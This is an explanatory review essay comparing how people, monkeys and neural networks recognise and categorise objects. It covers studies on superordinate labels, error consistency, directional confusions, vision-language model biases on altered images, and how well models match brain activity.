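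Some evidence suggests that a label's meaning matters, beyond simply having a label. *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021) describes experiments in which people learned to associate unfamiliar objects with words such as "sticky", "loud" and "nocturnal". Afterwards, rotating an object by up to 120 degrees interfered less with matching it to an upright one. Meaningless labels, such as numbers, did not have this effect.

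### Teaching networks broader categories

Ahn and colleagues asked whether meaningful categories would help networks too. They trained small CNNs on ImageNet photographs from 30 basic-level categories, such as bananas and vans, grouped into ten superordinate categories, such as fruit and vehicles. The networks had the same design and saw the same photographs, but one learned only basic labels, another learned only superordinate labels, and two learned both, in opposite orders.

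The researchers tested the networks on 467 other photographs, which they altered to six increasing degrees. To get an answer from a network, they averaged its internal responses to the training photographs of each category, then chose the category whose average was most similar to the response to the test picture. They described the decline in accuracy with the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × level

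where p is the probability of a correct answer, a reflects accuracy on unaltered pictures, and b is the change for each level of alteration. Each level therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^b. Their estimates for basic-level recognition give these multipliers:

| Training labels | Each level of noise | Each level of blur |
|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Basic, then superordinate | 0.42 | 0.34 |
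| Superordinate, then basic | 0.53 | 0.35 |

At the third noise level, the network trained on superordinate labels first had an estimated 41% chance of classifying a typical picture correctly, compared with 28% for the network trained only on basic labels. The superordinate-first network also had the highest shape bias, at 0.59. But its accuracy fell no more slowly than the basic-only network's when the researchers changed the brightness or shifted, rotated and resized the pictures.

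The network that learned the two sets of labels in the opposite order was no more robust to noise than the one trained only on basic labels, so learning both sets was not enough to improve robustness. However, the opposite-order network was trained last on broad categories, which may have weakened some of the finer distinctions.

In the most important comparison, Ahn and colleagues trained a network on broad categories made by grouping unrelated kinds at random, such as flutes, lemons and lions, and then trained it on the basic labels. This network was sometimes about as robust as the one that had learned the real categories first. They conclude that starting with coarse distinctions is generally helpful. The result is evidence against the idea that networks became more robust because they learned which kinds belong together. Some of the benefit both networks showed may have come from the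 extra stage of training.

The real categories may still have had some advantage, since the random groups matched them only in some cases. The networks were also much smaller than ResNet-50, with about one million adjustable weights compared with about 23 million. Even the best network lost about half its accuracy under alterations that hardly affect people, so the experiment cannot show what broad categories would do for a large modern model.

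### Category information without the right name

A network may also learn something about broad categories without labels for them. This is hard to detect with ordinary photographs, because members of a category tend to look alike. Fruits, for example, are often round and smooth. Kubilius and colleagues therefore used 54 photographs of objects from six categories, with similar shapes in different categories. They had people judge how similar the objects were in shape or in category, then compared these judgments with the responses of three CNNs.

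The networks' responses had correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 with people's shape judgments, close to the highest value possible given how much people disagreed. Correlations with category judgments were much weaker, even for just the 23 objects that appear among ImageNet's categories. Still, the networks had some category structure. GoogLeNet separated natural from man-made objects almost perfectly, although it wasn't trained to do so and had no labels for more than half the objects. These three networks were designed between 2012 and 2014, and some later models contain much more information about broad similarity.

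Having such information does not guarantee correct names. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, showed people and VGG-16 networks 42 kinds of object as photographs, careful line drawings and rougher sketches:

| Observer | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, ordinary ImageNet photographs | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16, repainted photographs | 79% | 50% | 14% |

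To see where the ordinary network went wrong, the researchers measured how differently each layer responded to every pair of objects, using 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two sets of responses. They compared the results for photographs and drawings. If a layer responds very differently to photographs of a lion and a hammer, it should also respond very differently to drawings of them.

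The two patterns became more alike up to the fourth of the network's five pooling stages, then diverged sharply. In an untrained VGG-16, the similarity rose in much the same way but did not fall afterwards, so training on photographs seems to have caused the later divergence. Because the rise also occurred without training, the similarity in the middle layers need not reflect knowledge of categories. Drawings keep roughly the same outlines as photographs, and even random filters respond to outlines.

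The late layers still contained some category information. A linear decoder fitted to their responses to drawings could tell natural objects from man-made ones in other drawings. A decoder fitted to their responses to photographs could not do this with drawings, so the information took a different form in drawings than in photographs. When the researchers retrained the later layers on about 51,000 drawings, the network named drawings as accurately as photographs, but it still did badly on sketches. To name drawings, the network had to connect what it already represented in them to the right names, and adding a rule that lions are animals would not make that connection.

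### What monkeys can learn without language

Some rules that sound abstract may depend largely on what things look like. In *Visual Categorization*, Binxu Wang (2026) discusses an experiment in which three monkeys learned to sort pictures by dragging them into one of two boxes on a touchscreen. The monkeys received juice for correct choices and had to work out the rule themselves.

Within about a week, the monkeys were sorting animate from inanimate things with about 90% accuracy. They also learned to separate natural from artificial objects, and mammals from other animals. On large sets of new photographs, they were right 75–93% of the time, and they did about as well on kinds of object that had not appeared in training. When sorting animate from inanimate things, they also did well on silhouettes and cartoons. When the researchers assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, the monkeys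 learned more slowly and did worse on new pictures.

Two rules based on human knowledge were much harder for the monkeys. They scored only 46–64% at separating things related to fire from things related to water, such as lighters from taps. They did no better than chance at separating objects from Western and Eastern cultures, such as Easter eggs from mooncakes. People were nearly perfect at both. Networks trained on images alone also did poorly, while CLIP did better than chance on both rules. Overall, the monkeys' choices were most like those of the image-only networks.

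Wang explains that new examples are important because they can reveal which rule a learner has adopted. If a learner sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other, the rule could be "bird or fish" or "flies or swims". A penguin would show which. The monkeys' success with new kinds of object shows that they learned more than a list of pictures, but they could still have used a combination of visible features that animals tend to share, without understanding what it means to be alive.

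A good deal of category structure can therefore be learned from appearance, without language. But mooncakes and Chinese knots belong together because of how people use them, which pictures of them don't show. The experiment doesn't establish that language is necessary for learning such connections, because the monkeys also lacked people's experience with these objects. CLIP's advantage could likewise come from its larger and more varied image collection as well as its text.

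### When knowledge overrides the picture

Knowledge can also lead to the wrong answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals, giving 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They then asked five vision-language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) how many legs each animal had.

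On the altered pictures, the five models were right 2.1% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 did best with 9.5%, while Gemini and Claude got every picture wrong. All five answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, but this doesn't prove that they could count legs, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without looking at its legs.

Relying on what is typical of a category makes sense for ordinary photographs. Suppose one dog in 100,000 has five legs, and the details of a picture favour five legs over four by 1,000 to 1. The odds are still 100 to 1 that the dog has four, and that the fifth "leg" is a tail or a shadow. But in a test full of altered animals, the usual number of legs no longer reliably predicts the actual number.

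Such models may encode the information about the extra leg. Linear decoders fitted to the image encoders of vision-language models reached 95.3% accuracy on leg counting. Vo and colleagues suggest that the language model's learned associations then interfere with this information. The decoders cannot have been fitted to the five commercial models, whose internal activity is not public, and they may have detected traces of the image editing instead of counting legs. Still, the result suggests better image features alone would not solve the problem.

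The researchers found similar failures with altered logos, flags and game boards. Across all seven kinds of picture, the models' average accuracy was 17%, and about three-quarters of their answers described the usual version of the subject rather than the altered one. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38%, while telling the models to rely only on the details of the image made little difference. Writing the subject's name on the picture made accuracy slightly worse. So naming the subject, which helps people see a hidden trumpet, can make a model less likely to notice an unusual detail. People with limited time also made mistakes, scoring between about 45% and 96%.

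The models also did badly on newly invented grids in which one square broke the pattern, so familiar facts were not the only cause. More than half of their wrong counts on these grids matched the count expected from the surrounding squares. GPT-5 and Grok-4 showed similar weaknesses, but all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to models available in late 2026.

### Learning new kinds of object

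People and models have fewer specifics to rely on when a category is new. For *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of 90 objects, each with an invented name. Some objects were familiar, some combined parts or textures of familiar things, and some were entirely new. The researchers then altered the objects step by step and asked 30 people and five vision-language models whether the name still applied, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

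Largely the same changes mattered for people and models. Removing parts, for example, mattered more than changing colours. But models kept rating the name as acceptable for longer. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average ratings were below 3, while most models' were between 4 and 6. By the last step, people rated new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models rated them about the same.

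We would expect this difference if people use their knowledge of familiar kinds to decide which changes are acceptable. People know that a chair without an arm is still a chair, but they don't know whether an unfamiliar object can lose a part and remain the same kind of thing. Accepting more changes therefore does not make the models more robust in any useful sense. One of them, Qwen2-VL, gave two completely different objects a rating of 6, indicating that they could share a name, in 30% of such cases.

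The models also often called familiar objects by their ordinary names, even after seeing them with invented ones. They used the invented names most readily for new objects. The five models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models, so larger models may behave differently.

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared 24 children aged five to seven with a small CNN. Both learned invented categories from six pairs of simple figures, in which size, shape or surface pattern determined whether a figure belonged. In the clear condition, the pairs made this feature easy to isolate. In the confusing condition, other features varied in misleading ways. The table gives scores when only one pair had a label:

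| Defining feature | Children, clear | CNN, clear | Children, confusing | CNN, confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 79% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 81% | 72% |
| Size | 69% | 91% | 56% | 100% |

Children found shape easy and size hard, while the CNN showed the opposite pattern. When size was the rule and the pairs were confusing, the children scored 48% even with all six pairs labeled. They seem to have expected shape to matter more than size. This abstract knowledge is useful in everyday life, where a large cup and a small cup are both cups, but it hindered the children when size was the rule.

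The children's and CNN's scores are not strictly comparable, because the children's count how many of the six category members they found, whereas the CNN's also include figures it had to reject. The CNN trained for 200 passes and received information about whether unlabelled pairs belonged together, while the children saw each pair for six seconds. These differences could more easily explain a gap in overall accuracy than the opposite patterns for shape and size. Qiu and Leong leave networks with earlier training for future work. Such networks might also have learned to expect shape to matter.

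### Comparing real and shuffled categories

The evidence for the claim about people is fairly good, at least when they have a hint about what to look for. To test the claim about networks, researchers would need to train two identical networks on the same photographs for the same time, changing only how basic kinds are grouped. One network would learn to group dogs with lions and vans with bicycles, while the other would learn randomly shuffled groups of the same size. Researchers would then teach both networks the same basic names and test them on the same drawings, distortions and unusual viewpoints.

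Ahn and colleagues' random groups provide a small version of this test. A larger one should use several shuffles, because a single random grouping might happen to put similar kinds together. It should also include a third network trained on groups whose members look alike but belong to different real categories, such as long thin fruits with long thin tools. Otherwise, the network trained on real categories might do better only because members of a category tend to look alike, as mammals do in having fur and four legs. A similar control would be useful for AligNet, whose gains in robustness may come partly from its powerful teacher.

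Knowledge of how kinds are related would have made recognition more robust only if the network with real categories kept more of its accuracy on altered pictures than both the shuffled network and the network with look-alike groups. If the real and shuffled networks both kept 70%, the content of the categories would have made no difference. If the shuffled network kept only 60% but the other two kept 70%, visual similarity would be enough to explain the benefit.

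## Whether equal accuracy means similar recognition

Two observers can be equally accurate for different reasons. Suppose a person recognises sheep by their bodies and a model recognises them by green hillsides. The person misses the 10% of sheep that are badly lit, and the model misses the 10% that are not on a hillside. Both score 90%, and would probably score about 90% on more pictures of the same sort. But if the next pictures show sheep in car parks, the person will do well and the model will fail. We could not have anticipated this from their equal scores, but we could have from a list of the pictures each had missed.

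Real comparisons show the same kind of difference. On rotated objects, for example, five vision networks were about as accurate as people who had only 40 milliseconds to look, but the networks and the people got different pictures wrong.

### Failing on the same images

Error consistency (κ) is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as chance would produce. On LAION-C, the photographs with six artificial distortions, Li and colleagues found values of 0 to 0.4 between people and models, although the caption of their graph gives 0.15 to 0.45. These values are no higher than the range for older models on other images. Li and colleagues conclude that models now outperform people on some distortions by using different information, probably including the background.

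Some of the low κ values may only reflect unequal accuracy. On the luminance checkerboard, one CLIP model correctly named 98.6% of the pictures, while the average person named 53.1%. With scores that far apart, κ across those pictures cannot exceed about 0.03, even if people also failed on every picture the model missed. Mosaics allow a fairer comparison because the best model and the average person scored within three percentage points of each other.

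LAION-C cannot show how consistent people are with one another, because only one person saw each image. In the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, where several people saw the same images, κ was roughly 0.2 higher between people than between people and models. Training models on 10 to 1,000 times as many images often narrowed this gap, but not on every set of images.

Klein and colleagues checked how much those κ values could vary by chance. They drew trials at random from the original data, allowing repeats, to make thousands of new sets of the same size, and recalculated κ for each. People's greater agreement with one another held up, but the ranking of the models was much less certain, since every model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the primate visual system, a CLIP model came first for error consistency,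 but any of the top ten could have been second.

They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. LAION-C has about 1,900 human responses for each distortion, but only about 380 at each strength level, and Li and colleagues did not report confidence intervals. So small differences in κ between models on LAION-C are not worth interpreting.

### Comparing errors at equal difficulty

Shared errors are also hard to interpret when images of very different difficulty are mixed together. Easy images produce few errors to compare, and impossible ones make everyone guess. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore sorted the images by how hard people found them. They reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets of pictures from 2021 and calculated a score for each alteration at each strength:

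Δ = (L_altered − L_original) / s

L is the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) across people, where p is a person's accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of that quantity for unaltered pictures. Unaltered pictures had an L of 2.14, or about 89% correct, and an s of 0.28. Δ is the difference between L for altered and unaltered pictures, divided by s. If everyone named 73% of some blurred pictures correctly, L would be 1.0 and Δ would be (1.0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.1. Noisy pictures that everyone named with 73% accuracy would count as equally hard, even if they looked very different from the blurred ones.

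The researchers sorted the alterations into four groups by this score and set aside the hardest group, in which people were only guessing. They then compared 31 models with people on moderately hard and very hard images, which they call near-OOD and far-OOD. (Here "OOD" describes difficulty for people, not distance from a model's training images.)

Besides κ, they measured misclassification agreement, which compares the wrong names two observers give to the images both get wrong. κ does not depend on these names. Suppose a person and a model both fail on 20 images and give the same wrong name for 8 of them, or 40%, when chance would produce 10%. Their misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33.

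For each model, the researchers averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A model that agreed with people as well as people agree with one another would score 1, and none came close. The order of the model types depended on difficulty:

| Model type | Moderately hard images | Very hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models (CLIP and BLIP) | More human-like than ViTs | More human-like than CNNs |
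| CNNs | More human-like than ViTs | Least human-like |
| Vision transformers | Least human-like | Similar to vision-language models |

The vision transformers ranked low on moderately hard images even though they were often at least as accurate as the other models, so poor recognition does not explain their ranking. The CNNs' low ranking on very hard images is more ambiguous. Their κ fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise, but this may only reflect their low accuracy.

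Architecture alone cannot explain the differences. The CNNs were trained only on ImageNet, while the CLIP models were trained on far larger collections of images with text. Xu and colleagues also counted EfficientNet, which is a CNN, among the vision transformers. Their more secure finding is that one person's failure on an image predicts another person's failure better than it predicts any model's.

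### Which category is mistaken for which

A network can also confuse two categories more often in one direction than in the other. If it calls 10% of cats "dog" but only 4% of dogs "cat", the two rates differ by 6 percentage points. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured these differences for all 120 pairs of the sixteen usual categories. Breadth is the share of pairs in which the two rates differ at all, and strength is the average difference in those pairs.

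Three categories form three pairs. An observer whose differences across these pairs are 6, 0 and 0 points has a breadth of one-third and a strength of 6 points. An observer whose differences are 2, 2 and 2 points has a breadth of 1 and a strength of 2 points. Both observers' differences total 6 points, but the first observer has one strong tendency rather than three weak ones.

People were more like the second observer. On the distorted pictures from 2018, they had a breadth of 0.71 and a strength of 4.2 points, compared with 0.54 and 14.1 points for the networks, all of which were CNNs. The networks' mistakes tended to fall into a few categories, and those categories changed with the distortion. On a measure of how constant the most common wrong answer stayed, people scored 0.73 and the networks between 0.21 and 0.46. A network's most common wrong answer under one distortion was often different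 under the next.

The researchers then examined 15 newer models, using the pictures and human answers from 2021:

| Observer | Breadth | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 2.2 points | 62% |
| Vision transformers, including CLIP | 0.47 | 5.9 points | 71% |
| CNNs trained on labelled and unlabelled images | 0.45 | 6.0 points | 70% |
| CNNs trained without labels | 0.55 | 6.4 points | 65% |
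| Large CNNs (BiT-M) | 0.58 | 5.0 points | 67% |
| CNNs trained on repainted photographs | 0.65 | 5.5 points | 62% |
| BagNets | 0.72 | 9.0 points | 39% |

Even the models with the highest error consistency, such as CLIP, made unusual mistakes, so the images a model fails on can overlap relatively well with those people fail on while its wrong answers still differ from theirs.

The gap in breadth is probably exaggerated, however. Even a tiny difference counts toward breadth, so more trials reveal more unequal pairs. People had about 308 trials per category, compared with 77 for each model. When the researchers reduced the 2018 human data to the number of trials one person had completed, breadth fell to 0.33. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, which leaves more pairs with no confusions.

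The result for strength is more convincing, at least for the older networks. In the 2018 data, individual people averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while ordinary CNNs averaged 12 or more. Training on one distortion reduced strength to 3.0 points, and training on a mixture of noises reduced it to 2.5, but breadth stayed at 0.50 and 0.58, respectively. Those networks had fewer strong tendencies but did not develop the many weak ones that people have.

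### Accuracy and resemblance to the brain

For several years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted brain activity better. Researchers test this by showing the same pictures to a monkey and a network. They fit a weighted sum of the network's internal values to each neuron's responses, then check the predictions on other pictures. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that progress in predicting brain activity has stopped and partly reversed.

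On Brain-Score, the best predictions of activity in the inferotemporal cortex improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%. The best models at that accuracy explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate models explained less. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of models on a second set of recordings from monkeys. EVA-02, from the family of vision transformers that did best on LAION-C, matched the monkeys' neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

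The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object, and calculated which pixels most affected each network's answer. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, capturing about half of the variation in their markings. More accurate models matched people less well, sometimes because they relied on backgrounds or watermarks. Training networks to use the parts that people had marked improved their match with both people and monkey neurons. High accuracy therefore does not rule out human-like features, but ordinary training no longer leads towards them.

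The decline might be specific to models trained or fine-tuned to classify still photographs. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (2026), Kohitij Kar compared image and video models with people and monkeys. Models that learn to predict what happens next in a video best matched the monkeys' brain activity, and they also performed well when an object's appearance changed but its motion did not. Even these models did not reproduce how the monkeys' responses shifted over time from depending mostly on appearance to following motion regardless of appearance.

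Some researchers instead expect networks trained on large, varied datasets to come to represent the world in the same way, perhaps even the way the brain does. Mineault (2026) describes this hypothesis in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* and notes that later work disputes how generally it holds. Agreement among models would not show that they match the brain, since they could all converge on a representation that differs from the brain's.

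Most of these recordings come from monkeys. In the sorting experiment that Wang discusses, monkeys' choices were more like those of image-only networks than those of people. A better model of a monkey's visual system is therefore not necessarily a better model of human recognition.

### Predicting the model from the brain

The usual test of whether a model resembles the brain predicts neurons' responses from the model's units, and it can also make a model look more brain-like than it is. Suppose a neuron responds to long, thin objects, and a network has one unit that does the same and another that responds to grass. The test can predict the neuron perfectly from the first unit and ignore the second, even if the recorded neurons carry no information about grass and so can't be used to predict the second unit.

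Kar's group at York University therefore tested the match in reverse. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes this kind of test. Researchers fit a weighted sum of the neurons' responses to each model unit, measure how much of the unit's variation the sum explains on new images, and average the results over all units.

InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026) reports that the York group used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, plus 300 line drawings and other stylised pictures. The models predicted the neurons' responses fairly well, but many of the models' features were much harder to predict from the neurons. The researchers found no such imbalance when they compared one brain with another, so it is less likely to have arisen because recordings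 sample only a small part of the brain. Brain areas they did not record could still hold some of the information missing from the recorded neurons.

New images can also reveal differences between models that seem equally good. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models predicted brain activity about equally well, but differed in performance when researchers used them to design images meant to make a monkey's neurons fire at chosen rates.

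### Better-than-human strategies and predictable failures

An engineer may not want a model to recognise things as people do. Linsley and colleagues accept that unfamiliar strategies may be very valuable in tasks such as analysing medical images, where a useful pattern may be invisible to a doctor. Different errors can also be an advantage when a person and a model check the same images. This table shows what κ means for two observers who are each right 80% of the time:

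| κ | Images both get wrong | Model's error rate when the person is wrong | Model's error rate when the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 10% |

When κ is 0, the two observers are both wrong on only 4% of the images, so the pair could in principle catch most mistakes if they had a way to decide which one is right when they disagree.

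The engineer loses the ability to judge from an image whether the model is likely to fail. At a κ of 0.5, the model is six times as likely to fail on an image that a person gets wrong as on one the person gets right. At a κ of 0, the person's success or failure doesn't help predict the model's. Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a model easier to trust because people can anticipate them.

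Other models can partly replace human judgement. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers tend to classify images similarly, even when their architectures differ. An image's difficulty for machines, measured by their confidence or agreement, predicted machine accuracy much better than it predicted human accuracy. A second model may therefore be a better guide than a person to where the first will fail, but for the same reason it is less likely to catch the first model's mistakes. The engineer can also test the model directly on the kinds of image it will encounter, if those kinds can be anticipated.
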